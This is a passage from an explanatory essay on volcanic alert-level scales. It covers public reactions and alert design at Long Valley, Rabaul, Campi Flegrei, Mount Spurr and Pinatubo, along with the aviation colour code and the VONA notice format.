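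According to *A volcano near Mammoth Lakes didn't erupt in 1982* (2022), an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, tourism fell sharply afterwards, dozens of businesses reportedly closed, and estate agents claimed that sales were down by as much as 50%. About 40% of residents, more than 2,000 people, reportedly left over the next two years. These are local claims, and the notice was not the only possible cause. The Los Angeles Times (1995) blamed both the notice and the earthquakes, and the United States was also in recession in 1982.

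Many townspeople blamed the scientists. They called the agency the United States Guessing Survey, and restaurants and hotels put up signs telling geologists to stay away. An estate agent told David Hill, who led the monitoring, that somebody would put a bomb in his car.

This hostility made it harder to prepare for an eruption. In January 1983 an earthquake swarm shook the town almost constantly for a couple of weeks, while heavy snow blocked roads, including the only paved one out. Scientists thought the swarm resembled those before the 1980 eruption of Mount St. Helens and nearly raised the notice to a watch, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Volcanic Hazard Downgraded at Mammoth*. The chairman of the county board ordered a second road out of town, and voters removed him in a special election that summer.

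The road gave the town a second way out, but it opened as the "Mammoth Scenic Loop", and in January 1985 no sign in town directed motorists to it in an emergency. Gary Flynn, a local politician, took credit for the name and said that drawing attention to an escape route would only make people think about volcanoes.

### Changing the scale at Long Valley

The USGS soon scrapped the three levels. It kept one formal warning and passed on anything less serious informally. Fearnley dates the change to 11 October 1983, citing the US government's official register, while the Los Angeles Times put it in spring 1984.

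Dallas Peck, the agency's director, said the old system came from weather forecasting and worked well for hurricanes, which forecasters can see coming, but less well for eruptions. He denied that critical letters from Mammoth Lakes had swayed the agency, although Flynn readily admitted that he and others had lobbied hard. Peck's argument was reasonable, but it doesn't explain why he left out the scientists who knew Long Valley best. Several of them complained to the newspaper that nobody had consulted them.

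A single warning that needed the director's signature also proved too slow. Mauna Loa in Hawaii began to erupt on 25 March 1984, but the formal warning did not come until 29 March. Individual observatories started to write their own scales.

Long Valley got a new alert scheme in 1991. Carbon dioxide seeping from the ground had killed more than 100 acres of forest, and a new town government kept asking how worried it should be. Hill and his colleagues drew up five levels, from E for weak unrest to A for an eruption likely within hours to days. The local scientist in charge now set the level, and the scheme included rules for lowering it. That same year, scientists at Pinatubo in the Philippines borrowed from this scheme and from Rabaul's.

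Most people did not know what a "D-level" alert meant, only that it sounded serious, and businesses again complained about bad publicity. In June 1997 the observatory replaced the letters with four colours. It gave each colour a printed shape, modelled on the signs that grade ski slopes, so that skiers would understand the order at a glance.

*Response Plan for Volcano Hazards in the Long Valley Caldera* (Hill, Dzurisin and colleagues, 2002) sets out detailed thresholds for each colour. The table gives examples.

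| Colour | Example of activity | How often to expect it | Minimum time before stepping down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green: no immediate risk | Anything up to strong unrest, such as 500 small earthquakes in a day | Strong unrest every few months to years | 1 to 3 days for the steps within green |
| Yellow: watch | Intense unrest, such as a swarm with a magnitude 5 earthquake | Years to decades | 14 days |
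| Orange: warning | Ground moving more than 50 mm a day, with other signs of shallow magma | Decades to centuries | 7 days, then yellow |
| Red: eruption in progress | Any eruption, including a steam explosion | Centuries | 1 day, then orange |

The last column gives the stand-down rules, which set how long a level must stay in force after activity drops below its threshold. Hill and colleagues included them because volcanoes often go quiet for a few hours or days just before they erupt. The scientist in charge could override any of the numbers. The plan gives no probabilities because nobody has measured the signs that precede an eruption at Long Valley, where the last one in the area was about 250 years ago.

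Hill and colleagues also worked out that the earlier unrest would have reached yellow only twice, in May 1980 and January 1983. In May 1982, when the notice caused such anger, the colour would have been green. Fearnley found that by 2011 the volcano had never left green under this system, although a swarm in late 1997 came close to yellow. By 2002 the centre of the caldera stood more than 70 cm higher than in 1978.

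Long Valley's scientists had set the threshold for yellow above most of the unrest they had seen, which avoided a middle level that lasts for years. Yellow would then be rare enough for people to notice. When activity increased but stayed below the threshold, the scientists telephoned officials. But a resident who looked only at the colour could not tell a quiet month from a day with 500 earthquakes, because both counted as "no immediate risk".

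Relations with the town recovered slowly. Hill spent years travelling to Mammoth Lakes and handing out a pamphlet about living with a restless volcano, and in 2019 scientists ran a course on volcanic crises in the town's fire station. But the alert colour has never changed from green, so nobody knows how residents would react to a new public alert.

### Rabaul's year at stage 2

Rabaul's authorities raised the alert level and kept it raised for a year. The ground at one end of Matupit Island, in Rabaul's harbour, had risen by more than a metre between 1973 and 1983, and from August 1983 the uplift and earthquakes intensified sharply. A few months earlier, a United Nations specialist had drawn up a disaster plan with local officials, with four stages of alert. Each stage was a forecast of how soon an eruption would come: years to months at stage 1, months to weeks at stage 2, weeks to days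 at stage 3, and days to hours at stage 4.

The authorities declared stage 2 on 29 October 1983. In January 1984 Peter Lowenstein, the head of the observatory, said that the volcano seemed to be on an "irreversible course" and that an eruption was much more likely within the next few months. Three scientists on Guadeloupe had also used the word "irreversible" in 1976, and the expected eruption did not follow in either case. The Australian magazine Inside Story reports 1,717 earthquakes in one day. In April 1984 there were more than 13,000 earthquakes, and the island stood about 1.6 metres above its 1973 height.

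Then the earthquakes became less frequent. The authorities went back to stage 1 in November 1984, and by the middle of 1985 earthquakes had returned to their earlier level. Stage 2 meant that an eruption was expected within months, but it lasted about a year without one, so it was strictly a false alarm.

The plan described stage 2 as a time of increased risk when the public did not yet need to act, but many people acted anyway. As many as 40% of the villagers in the most dangerous areas may have moved away, and some foreign residents left for Australia. Insurers raised their premiums sharply or refused cover, and banks then stopped approving loans. Johnson puts the total cost of the emergency preparations at possibly more than 20 million kina, the national currency, and reports that many people considered the money wasted. A compulsory evacuation would have cost far more, about $1 billion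 for a year at Guadeloupe's monthly rate.

The press made the observatory's work harder. An Australian weekly put "Rabaul's killer volcano" on its cover, with a photograph of an ordinary weather cloud that looked like an eruption. The already overworked staff struggled with visits from journalists and worried residents until the disaster committee set up an information unit.

The money did buy useful preparations. Officials put up maps of danger areas and assembly points, cut back branches over the roads, repaired old airstrips and wharves outside the caldera, and rehearsed evacuations. Parliament passed eight laws to support disaster planning. The prime minister announced that if Rabaul erupted, the government would develop the town of Kokopo as the new administrative centre.

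### The eruption of 1994

Rabaul erupted nearly ten years after the alert ended, with much less warning than the earlier unrest might have suggested. A survey on 15 September 1994 found that Matupit Island had risen by about 25 mm in two months, similar to the average rate in the decade before the 1983 crisis. Earthquakes in the preceding months had given little or no warning, according to the Global Volcanism Network (1994). At 2:51 am on 18 September, two earthquakes, the larger of magnitude 5.1, began 27 hours of vigorous shaking. On the morning of 19 September, the volcanoes Tavurvur and Vulcan erupted on opposite sides of the harbour.

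The observatory's scientists had been right about where an eruption was likely. In the 1980s they favoured the explanation that magma was moving sideways underground to feed Tavurvur and Vulcan, which had both erupted before. Some people suspected instead that a new volcano would emerge from the harbour floor, where the bulge was greatest. Timing was much harder to predict, because the most violent unrest the scientists had ever recorded passed without an eruption, and the eruption came later, after a quiet period.

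This is a serious problem for a scale with stages lasting months, weeks and days. Officials had 27 hours, and waiting for activity to pass through each stage in turn would have taken weeks. Waiting for a first small explosion might have left even less time. Newhall and Dzurisin cite geological evidence that Rabaul's great eruptions of 3,500 and 1,400 years ago began with small explosions and built up quickly, possibly within a few hours.

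The earlier alarm seems to have helped residents respond in 1994. UCCS's *Learning From Experience*, a university teaching page, describes people recognising the signs they had learned about in the 1980s and leaving before officials issued a warning. People in Rabaul were fairly used to earthquakes, but a businessman quoted in RNZ's *30th anniversary of the twin eruptions of Rabaul* remembered the first one on 18 September as massive, knocking cups off his sink and throwing water out of the tanks outside. Kokopo, which the prime minister had chosen in 1984, became the main evacuation centre, although its shops had reportedly run out of food by the Thursday after the eruption, according to the USGS.

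The evidence that the alarm helped is weak. A teaching page on the value of preparation is likely to favour cases where preparation worked, and more than a day of violent shaking might have made people leave even without training. Some residents would also have known about the eruption of 1937, which killed at least 507 people. Still, these accounts don't describe residents ignoring the danger because of a false alarm ten years earlier.

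Institutions lost interest sooner than residents did. In 1987 an Australian university installed tide gauges in the harbour that could have shown changes in ground height almost as they happened. Funding for the live system then lapsed, and journalists and foreign volcanologists turned to other volcanoes. The decline in funding and equipment was clearer than the public complacency that observatory staff had feared.

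### Campi Flegrei: yellow since 2012

Campi Flegrei has been at yellow, the second of its four levels, since 2012. The ground there slowly rises and sinks, a movement called bradyseism. During an earlier episode in 1982–84, the authorities moved many residents out of Pozzuoli, the port town at the volcano's centre, and no eruption followed.

Italian officials discussed raising the alert level from yellow to orange in the autumn of 2023. The Major Risks Commission, an expert panel that advises the government, met in late October and concluded that the evidence that magma was involved had become stronger. Nello Musumeci, the minister for civil protection, told a parliamentary committee that officials had to be ready to move quickly above yellow, as L'Unione Sarda's *Campi Flegrei, Musumeci* reported. According to Blitz Quotidiano, the commission described magma rising from a reservoir at a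 depth of 7 to 8 km to another at 4 km, and Musumeci had suggested orange.

Officials kept the level at yellow. L'Unione Sarda reported that Carlo Doglioni, then president of INGV, the national institute that monitors the volcano, expected the ground to start rising again but saw no evidence of greater danger. The two positions are compatible, since magma can feed a reservoir and lift the ground without being on its way to the surface. But the public heard that a minister was considering orange while Doglioni saw no new danger.

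The commission then asked for an update to the scale in May 2024, a working group finished its proposal in January 2025, and a decree of 30 October 2025 introduced the new version. Protezione Civile's *Aggiornamento dei livelli di allerta per lo stato di attività del vulcano* (2025) describes the revised scale, which keeps the four colours but divides yellow and orange into two phases each to show more clearly how unstable the volcano has become. For each level, the scale covers the expected measurements, the likelihood of progress towards an eruption, the possible hazards and how long the volcano is likely to stay at that level. Officials can also go from any level straight to red, because the unrest may not develop gradually.

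A move to orange would depend on expert judgement of the evidence as a whole. Fabrizio Curcio, then head of the Civil Protection Department, said the level is based on the commission's regular reviews of the scientific results, according to Blitz Quotidiano. Under the revised scale, the experts would have to conclude that the volcano was less stable than in the second phase of yellow and more likely to progress towards an eruption. Orange would also move the emergency services from "attention" to "pre-alarm".

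In February 2026 the ground rose by about 10 mm, compared with 30 mm a month at the beginning of 2025, and there were 254 earthquakes, according to Cronache della Campania's *Campi Flegrei, the ground slows* (2026). Researchers from INGV and the University of Geneva studied 75 years of bradyseism and concluded that current conditions could not produce an eruption. Cronache della Campania's *Campi Flegrei, the INGV study* (2026) explains that, in their worst case, magma may be present at a depth of 4 km, but there is too little of it to be likely to reach the surface. This is reassuring about present conditions, but more magma could arrive later.

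Judged by ground movement alone, Campi Flegrei would have had a different colour under Long Valley's code. It would have been green, in the "moderate-to-strong unrest" category. To justify yellow, ground movement had to exceed 5 mm a day for two days. Even at the peak rate of 30 mm a month, the ground at Campi Flegrei was rising by about 1 mm a day.

The Italian choice is still defensible. In 2023, officials counted 85,000 residents and 15,000 buildings in the zone they had marked out for the unrest, whereas Mammoth Lakes has just over 5,000 permanent residents. When more people are in danger, modest precautions are worth taking at a lower probability of eruption. Yellow also has a different purpose at each volcano. At Long Valley, a team of scientists would go to the volcano for a few weeks under yellow, while at Campi Flegrei the level covers unrest that may last for many years.

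Magma also moved and then stalled at Santorini in 2025, but the state of emergency there lasted less than four weeks, so officials did not face this problem.

### Staying ready or ceasing to notice

An alert level that stays raised for years could keep preparations going, or people could get used to it and stop paying attention. Long Valley and Rabaul don't test this directly, because Long Valley's scientists kept the colour at green and Rabaul had been back at stage 1 for almost ten years when its final unrest began. Campi Flegrei does test it, but without an eruption there nobody can say how well its residents would respond.

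Some evidence suggests that the yellow alert level has kept officials active. They have marked out the zone most affected by the unrest, planned more evacuation exercises and rewritten the scale. By August 2026 the permanent network had 27 seismic stations on land and at sea, supplemented by seven mobile stations, according to the Osservatorio Vesuviano's *Bollettino di Sorveglianza Campi Flegrei* (2026). The alert level may not be the only reason for this work, because strong earthquakes and rapid uplift would have put pressure on officials anyway.

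People also still pay attention to the colour, at least when it might change. After a meeting with national officials, the mayor of Bacoli, a town in the caldera, told residents that the most important news was that the alert remained yellow, Road TV Italia reported. That shows interest in a possible move to orange, but not that residents know what yellow requires of them or would leave if told to. Surveys and full-scale drills could measure those things better.

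The argument that people become habituated to an alert rests partly on how little they learn from a level that stays the same. After more than ten years at yellow, a resident who checks the colour each morning learns only that officials have not changed their assessment. The monthly uplift and earthquake figures give more new information. Splitting yellow into two phases should help, because officials can now signal a change without going to orange. Giving an expected duration should help too, since people who know that yellow may last for years have less reason to see each quiet year as a failed forecast.

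Quiet years can be weak evidence that the risk of an eruption is low. In an invented example where the chance of an eruption is 2% a year, there is a 75% chance that 14 years will pass without one. By the cost-to-loss rule, a yearly drill that costs 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 100 is worth repeating for as long as the risk stays at 2%, but keeping the town empty, at 100 units a year to prevent a loss of 500, would not be worthwhile even in the first year.

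A long-held middle level therefore suits precautions that people can repeat, such as drills, clear roads and stronger buildings. These precautions need to be in place before the level rises. Rabaul had 27 hours of strong warning, and Italian officials can now go directly from yellow to red, so residents of Campi Flegrei who are waiting for orange before they prepare may never see it.

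## The aviation colour code: a separate scale for aircraft

The aviation colour code grades the danger of volcanic ash to aircraft in four colours: green, yellow, orange and red. The Alaska Volcano Observatory devised it in 1990, during an eruption of Redoubt, a volcano 180 km southwest of Anchorage. It has since become an international standard, unlike any scale for people on the ground.

### Redoubt, 1989–90

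Redoubt began to erupt on 14 December 1989, after 21 quiet years. The next day an explosion sent ash at least 12 km into the air. Ninety minutes later, a Boeing 747-400 bound for Anchorage flew into the drifting cloud 280 km northeast of the volcano. All four engines lost thrust about a minute and a half later, and the aircraft fell more than 3.5 km towards mountainous terrain before the crew restarted them. It landed safely with more than $80 million in damage, as Guffanti and Miller recount in *A volcanic activity alert-level system for aviation* (2013).

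A forecast of the eruption's start could not have prevented this, because the eruption was already in its second day. The observatory needed a quick way to tell people who weren't geologists what the volcano was doing. On 8 February 1990 it introduced its colour code, which left out volcanological details that pilots, weather forecasters and dispatchers (who plan flights from the ground) did not need. Orange stood for a small ash eruption, expected or confirmed, with a plume unlikely to rise above 25,000 feet (7.6 km). Red stood for a large one with a plume likely to rise above that height. Most flights over the North Pacific cruise above 25,000 feet.

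The code was next tested in 1992, when Mount Spurr had three explosive eruptions. The ash disrupted flights as far away as the eastern United States for a day but damaged no aircraft. Russian scientists in Kamchatka adopted the code in 1993. In 1994 the volcano Klyuchevskoy sent ash more than 15 km up and into the North Pacific air routes, again without damaging any aircraft. These results are encouraging, but they can't all be credited to the code, since the accident at Redoubt had also made airlines and regulators much more wary of ash.

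### What the colours mean

In 1997 the Alaskan scientists added time windows, so that yellow meant an eruption within weeks, orange within a few days and red within 24 hours. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel, endorsed the code that year but left out the windows because it doubted that volcanoes worldwide would erupt within them. Rabaul had not done so in 1983–84.

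ICAO's experts revised the definitions again in 2004. They dropped the 25,000-foot threshold because ash can be dangerous at any height. They also stopped defining yellow as an increased potential for eruption, since a restless volcano may well go back to green. The table gives the current definitions and the response to each colour. Guffanti and Miller describe the responses for orange and red, and those for green and yellow follow from the definitions.

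| Colour | Activity at the volcano | What an airline can do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Normal and not erupting | Fly as usual |
| Yellow | Unrest above the known background; or activity has dropped but could increase again | Follow updates and check which routes pass near the volcano |
| Orange | Heightened unrest with increased likelihood of eruption; or an eruption with little or no ash | Load extra fuel and arrange alternative airports |
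| Red | An eruption with significant ash is imminent or under way | Route flights around the danger, and divert or cancel them if necessary |

The code leaves these decisions to the airlines. A volcano that constantly emits a little ash is rated orange whether it is beside an airport or far from any air route, although the risk to flights is very different.

Orange covers both a volcano that may erupt and one that is erupting mildly, much as the American Watch level does for hazards on the ground. This is less of a problem for aircraft because both situations require the same watchfulness, and a volcano can go from one to the other with little warning or while hidden by cloud. The precautions also cost much less than an evacuation, so they are worth taking at a much lower probability of eruption.

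### How a notice reaches a flight

The Alaska Volcano Observatory does not normally have staff on duty around the clock. Computer alarms alert on-call scientists when the instruments pick up a change. Staff work continuous shifts at red and sometimes at orange. Once they confirm an ash cloud, some telephone the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, and the National Weather Service. Meanwhile, others write a standard message called a Volcano Observatory Notice for Aviation (VONA).

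The observatory sends the VONA to three offices:

- The air traffic control centre for the region briefs its controllers. When the code goes to orange or red, the FAA also publishes a notice that pilots and dispatchers read before a flight.
- The meteorological watch office, which is the aviation weather office for the area, uses the information in its own warnings to flights.
- The Volcanic Ash Advisory Centre looks for the ash in satellite images, forecasts where the wind will take it and issues advisories. There are nine such centres worldwide. At orange or red, the one in Anchorage checks satellite images of the volcano more often.

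The telephone calls matter because an explosive eruption can send ash to cruising altitude within a few minutes, while the written notice usually takes tens of minutes. At 800 km/h, an aircraft covers about 270 km in 20 minutes, which is roughly how far the 747 was from Redoubt when it met the ash.

An orange code issued before an eruption avoids this race. Guffanti and Miller point out that it leads to the only official aviation warning of ash that is not yet in the air. On 25 January 2009, for instance, before Redoubt's explosions began in March, the FAA told pilots that increased earthquake activity at the volcano might lead to an eruption and asked them to report any ash they saw.

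ICAO accepted the VONA format in 2010, after the Alaskan observatory had tested a prototype with pilots, dispatchers, controllers and forecasters. An observatory issues a VONA when it changes the colour, or when activity changes significantly within a colour. The 2010 version had 16 numbered fields, including the time, the volcano's position and height, the current and previous colours, a short summary of the activity, the height of any ash cloud and the source of that estimate, and telephone numbers for the scientists.

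A fixed format can still confuse readers. Alaska Volcano Observatory's *Volcanic Activity Notice* (2024), which raised Mount Spurr to yellow that October, listed the cloud height as "Unknown". Spurr was not erupting and there was no ash cloud, but a hurried dispatcher might have thought there was a cloud of uncertain height. ICAO's format had a phrase for this case, stating that no ash cloud had been produced.

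### Where the ground and air scales part

In the United States, Normal usually goes with green, Advisory with yellow, Watch with orange and Warning with red. The USGS allows two mismatches, both at the top of the scales. This makes sense because, before an eruption, scientists base both grades on the same unrest. Once they know the kind of eruption, they can tell whether it mainly threatens people on the ground or in the air.

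The agency's example of a Watch with a red aviation code is a plume that drops little ash on towns but drifts into air routes. A lava flow that heads for a town but produces hardly any ash could justify a Warning with an orange code. Guffanti and Miller give a large, fast flow of volcanic debris as another example.

A colour meant for aircraft can mislead people on the ground. When Spurr stopped exploding on 18 August 1992, the observatory lowered the code from red to orange. This confused Anchorage residents, because ash kept falling on the city for another three hours. The change was right for aviation, because the code describes activity at the vent and the ash advisory centres track the drifting cloud.

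### Alaska's record, 2002–2011

Guffanti and Miller counted how many days Alaskan volcanoes spent at each colour from 2002 to 2011. The observatory raised 13 volcanoes above green or "unassigned", and eight of them erupted. At least one volcano was at yellow on 67% of days, and at least one was at orange or red on 12%. The total time at orange was about a tenth of the total at yellow, and the total at red was about a tenth of the total at orange.

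The figure of eight out of 13 shows that yellow was common and often ended without an eruption, so an airline that cancelled flights at every yellow would rarely have run its full schedule. It is not a success rate for the code, because it counts volcanoes rather than separate episodes of unrest, and because the observatory raised the code for some volcanoes only after an eruption had started. At Okmok in 2008, the detectable warning signs began less than five hours before the eruption, and the code skipped yellow.

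Red was rare and short, sometimes lasting only a few hours before the observatory went back to orange. The longest unbroken spell was eight days, at Redoubt in 2009. Airlines accept quick changes because they are used to weather warnings. A long red without ash can lead them to take expensive, unnecessary precautions.

Redoubt also shows that the colour code can rise and fall before an eruption. The observatory raised the code to yellow on 5 November 2008 and to orange on 25 January 2009, where it stayed for 44 days. It went back to yellow on 10 March, to orange on 15 March and to yellow again on 18 March. It returned to orange on 21 March and first reached red the next day, so a dispatcher who relaxed when the code first came down would have had little time to prepare again. The volcano produced 19 explosions with ash over the following two weeks.

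Guffanti and Miller conclude that the code has worked well in Alaska, though they acknowledge that nobody had formally surveyed its users. Both worked for the USGS, which helps run the observatory. Their main evidence is that the FAA, weather agencies and airlines built the colours into their procedures. This shows that the colours are useful to those organisations, but not how many encounters with ash the code has prevented.

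### Uneven adoption and the rules of 2025

By 2013 the United States, Russia, New Zealand and Iceland used the colour code, and the Philippines, Papua New Guinea and Indonesia used it in part. Iceland adopted it after ash from Eyjafjallajökull disrupted air travel across Europe in 2010. In parts of Southeast Asia and the Pacific, the ash advisory centre in Darwin, Australia, assigned provisional colours, checking with the local observatories when necessary.

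Many observatories see the people living near a volcano as their main responsibility, and some have too few instruments to grade their volcanoes reliably. Others already use colours in their alerts for people on the ground. Campi Flegrei's ground scale has the same four colours as the aviation code but with different meanings, so using both there could easily cause confusion.

The VONA was optional for a long time, and Acethorp's *Proposed Elevation of the Volcano Observatory Notice to Aviation* (2023) still described it as a "suggested format". In April 2025, ICAO (2025) adopted an amendment to the international rules on aviation weather services, with effect from 27 November. Countries already had to arrange for their observatories to report significant activity as quickly as practicable. According to *Evolution of the VONA* (2025), a presentation from the World Organization of Volcano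 Observatories (WOVO), the rules now also recommend that observatories send this information as a VONA. Observatories are still not required to use the format.

The new template has 20 elements instead of 16. ICAO's *Volcano Observatory Notice for Aviation (VONA)* (2026) calls for prescribed wording and a machine-readable version. This should make notices from different countries easier to compare and would prevent entries like Spurr's "Unknown". But prescribed phrases leave scientists less room to explain their reasoning in the notice.

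Putting the rules into practice has taken longer. WOVO's *New VONA structure and ICAO requirements* (2025) announced an online briefing for observatories on 3 December, nearly a week after the rules took effect. New Zealand's paper for an ICAO meeting, *Update on VONA Distribution*, reports that guidelines for making the notices available worldwide were still being prepared.

*ICAO Introduces New and Improved QVA Volcanic Ash Forecast* (AIN, 2026) reports that the advisory centres in London and Toulouse have begun to forecast how much drifting ash will be in the air as well as where it will be. These forecasts could help airlines judge whether aircraft can safely fly through very thin ash, a question raised by the disruption of 2010. The colour code only separates minor from significant ash at the volcano.

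### Mount Spurr: ten months at yellow

Spurr stands about 120 km west of Anchorage, and its explosions in 1992 closed the city's airport for 20 hours. On 16 October 2024 the Alaska Volcano Observatory raised its colour code from green to yellow. The ground had been swelling since March, earthquakes had become more frequent since April, and a small lake had appeared in the summit crater. The code stayed at yellow for 308 days, until 20 August 2025, and Spurr did not erupt in that time. The observatory repeatedly changed its written assessment during those months.

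| Date | New evidence | The observatory's assessment | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 October 2024 | A subtle rise in the rate and size of earthquakes | No sign that an eruption is imminent | Yellow |
| 6 February 2025 | About 125 earthquakes a week since October, up from 30 | No eruption and an eruption at the Crater Peak vent equally likely | Yellow |
| 12 March | Much more gas; new steam vents at Crater Peak | Eruption likely, but not certain, within weeks or months | Yellow |
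| 17 April | Fewer earthquakes; swelling slowed or paused | Less likely than in March, and the outcome less certain | Yellow |
| 28 May | No swelling since mid-March | Magma has stalled; likelihood gradually declining | Yellow |
| 29 July | Weaker shallow earthquakes and surface activity | Likelihood low but above background | Yellow |
| 20 August | Continued decline | Chance of an eruption soon extremely low | Green |

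The February assessment took the staff more than two weeks of discussion, the Anchorage Daily News (2025) reported. The Alaska Volcano Observatory's *Information Statement* (2025) of 6 February gave three scenarios: no eruption, an eruption at Crater Peak, and an eruption at the summit. The first two were equally likely and the third less so. If no other outcome was possible, the chance of no eruption was between 33% and 50%, and the chance of an eruption at either site was between 50% and 67%.

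The biggest change came in March, when measurements from flights on the 7th and 11th showed about 450 tonnes of sulphur dioxide a day coming from the summit, compared with less than 50 in December, and high concentrations of carbon dioxide at Crater Peak. The Alaska Volcano Observatory concluded that new magma had definitely entered the crust and might have opened a path to Crater Peak. It considered explosions like those of 1953 and 1992 more likely than a smaller eruption or none, and a much larger eruption unlikely.

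The code stayed at yellow even though Spurr in March fit a literal reading of the official definition of orange, which is heightened unrest with an increased likelihood of eruption. The observatory had written that it would raise the code to orange or red only if an eruption seemed likely within hours or days. In effect, it was using something close to its own 1997 time windows, which ICAO had left out of the international code.

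There was a reasonable case for staying at yellow. Spurr's instruments had picked up stronger signs about three weeks before the first eruption of 1992, so the scientists expected days to weeks of further warning. Waiting also left orange available to signal a change. But the same statement warned that an eruption could come with little or no additional warning and would be extremely dangerous for anyone flying over the volcano. Redoubt had spent 44 days at orange in 2009 before its explosions, and the precautions at orange cost fairly little. Guffanti and Miller call the line between yellow and orange a judgement call that may vary from volcano to volcano, and the observatory could have defended either colour at Spurr.

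The ground stopped swelling within about a week of the March statement, so the Alaska Volcano Observatory gave its highest odds of an eruption just as the magma was stalling. It could not be sure of this at the time, because the swelling had also paused the previous autumn and then resumed, and bad weather stopped all gas flights from 21 March until late April. In March the observatory had compared the high carbon dioxide readings with those before Redoubt's eruption in 2009. On 17 April it noted that emissions had been similarly high in 2004, when Spurr did not erupt, and said that the missing gas measurements made the outcome harder to judge.

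As on Guadeloupe, the lack of an eruption doesn't prove the assessment wrong. But the observatory gave no numerical probability in March, so nobody can check how well its "likely" matches how often eruptions follow.

### What the text added to the colour

Yellow meant that Spurr was restless. In written statements, scientists also told airlines whether the danger was growing or fading, which vent might erupt and what kind of eruption to expect. They listed the signs that would probably come next, such as continuous shaking and melting snow, so readers could judge new reports for themselves. In April they explained that they had less information than before, which the colour code cannot show. Lower odds of an eruption and poorer measurements are different reasons to change an assessment, and an airline might respond to them differently.

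The text took time to agree on, it used words such as "likely" that readers can interpret differently, and people had to look for it. According to Guffanti and Miller, air traffic meteorologists in Anchorage brief controllers from a map of Alaskan and Russian volcanoes marked with their current colours, which is a sensible way to keep track of dozens of volcanoes at once. But on 12 March Spurr had the same yellow marker as in October, and a controller would have had to open the statement to learn that scientists now expected an eruption.

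## Pinatubo 1991: staged warnings before a very large eruption

Mount Spurr's alert level stayed one step above the lowest for ten months, and the volcano did not erupt. In 1991 the alert level at Mount Pinatubo, in the Philippines, rose from Level 2 to Level 5, the top of its scale, in 27 days. Six days later Pinatubo had one of the largest eruptions of the 20th century. *FIRE and MUD*, a USGS collection of studies of the eruption, estimates that 3.7 to 5.3 cubic kilometres of magma came out, about ten times as much as at Mount St. Helens in 1980. A few hundred people died, but more than 60,000 had left before the eruption.

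Pinatubo had been quiet for about 500 years, and many people nearby did not believe it was a volcano. More than 30,000 people, many of them indigenous Aetas, lived on its slopes, and about 500,000 lived on the surrounding plains. Clark, a large American air base, lay about 14 km to the east. The Philippine Institute of Volcanology and Seismology (PHIVOLCS), which monitors the country's volcanoes, had no instruments at Pinatubo.

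### Magma, groundwater or a fault

On 2 April 1991, steam explosions opened a line of craters high on the volcano's north side. Aetas who lived nearby and the Catholic nuns who worked with them reported the explosions to PHIVOLCS in Manila the next day. They had also come in August 1990, a few weeks after a magnitude 7.8 earthquake about 100 km away, to report rumbling, cracks in the ground and a landslide. PHIVOLCS had told local officials then that volcanic activity was not the cause. This time the institute set up a seismograph, which recorded hundreds of small earthquakes within days, and recommended that everyone within 10 km of the summit leave. About 5,000 Aetas did, according to *Eruption Hazard Assessments and Warnings* by Punongbayan, Newhall and colleagues, the scientists who issued the warnings. They write candidly about mistakes.

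A team from the USGS arrived on 23 April with equipment it kept ready for such emergencies, and the two agencies set up a joint observatory at Clark. By 7 May their seismometers could locate the earthquakes. At least three-quarters came from a cluster about 5 km northwest of the summit, beneath a zone of young faults, so they could have been an ordinary tectonic swarm. Even if magma was the cause, an eruption might not follow, because similar swarms at Rabaul, Long Valley and Campi Flegrei had gone on for months or years without one. Until the end of May, the team put the chance of an eruption at very roughly 50%, according to Harlow, Power and colleagues in *Precursory Seismicity and Forecasting of the June 15, 1991, Eruption*.

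The most useful evidence in May was sulphur dioxide. Rising magma gives off a lot of it. The team expected hot groundwater to give off mainly a different sulphur gas, and a slipping fault to give off little or none. To measure sulphur dioxide, scientists fly a spectrometer under the volcano's plume and record how much ultraviolet sunlight the gas absorbs. They multiply the total across the plume by the wind speed to calculate how much gas the volcano emits each day. The team could not borrow a suitable plane, so on 13 May it tried to take measurements from an American helicopter, but the rotor blades interfered with the readings. *Monitoring Sulfur Dioxide Emission at Mount Pinatubo*, by Daag, Tubianosa and colleagues, lists the results.

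| Date | Sulphur dioxide, tonnes a day | What the team concluded |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May | 490 | Magma is involved |
| 28 May | 5,020 | Magma is rising |
| 30 May | 1,760 | Unclear; perhaps a temporary anomaly |
| 5 June | 260 | Something has blocked the gas |
| 7 June | 1,180 | Gas is escaping again as lava reaches the surface |
| 10 June | More than 13,000 | An explosive eruption may be imminent |

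When gas emissions fell in early June, the team thought the top of the rising magma had probably cooled and sealed the cracks through which gas had been escaping, which would cause pressure to build up underneath. They considered this more likely than the reassuring alternative, that the magma had stalled and lost its gas. The scientists were alarmed by both the earlier increase in gas, which suggested that magma was rising, and the decrease, which suggested that the gas was trapped.

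An interpretation that treats both more gas and less gas as bad signs deserves some suspicion, because it is hard to see what reading could count against it. At Pinatubo, the earthquakes made it more convincing. A second cluster developed directly under the steam vents from about 1 June and grew while the gas output dropped. If the magma had stalled, the earthquakes would probably have declined too, as they later did at Spurr. The drop was also much too large to be a measurement error. Light winds could make a reading wrong by 50 to 100%, but the output had fallen to about a twentieth of its peak.

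Later research changed part of the explanation. Groundwater absorbs sulphur dioxide, so emissions may have risen in May because the volcano was boiling its groundwater away, even if the magma released gas at a steady rate. The danger was much the same either way. *FIRE and MUD* reports that a sudden drop in gas has since preceded eruptions at Galeras in Colombia and Colima in Mexico. But high output alone is a poor guide. Daag and colleagues name four volcanoes, including Galeras and Etna, that emitted about 5,000 tonnes a day without a large explosive eruption following.

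Experienced volcanologists had misread low gas readings before. Newhall writes in *Volcanic Risk Mitigation that Could Have Been Derailed but Wasn't* that Haroun Tazieff, who had argued against evacuating Guadeloupe, took the very low gas output at Mount St. Helens in April 1980 as a sign that it would not have a serious eruption. The volcano erupted catastrophically six weeks later.

The gas data also helped the team reject bad advice. On 19 May a colleague overseas who had analysed some of the early earthquake recordings faxed his opinion that "the swarm itself is not very dangerous, although close watching is necessary." He thought it resembled many tectonic swarms near volcanoes. This was a reasonable interpretation of the earthquakes alone, and the team had considered it too. But the team had by then seen gas output rise for six days, and it set the advice aside. Punongbayan and colleagues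 note that Filipinos often defer to foreign experts, and that without the other data the fax could have been disastrous.

### Five levels in place of a prediction

PHIVOLCS introduced an alert scale for Pinatubo on 13 May, the day of the first gas measurement. The team had adapted it from the scales for Rabaul, Long Valley and Redoubt.

| Level | Signs at the volcano | Stated meaning |
|---|---|---|
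| No alert | Background activity; quiet | No eruption in the foreseeable future |
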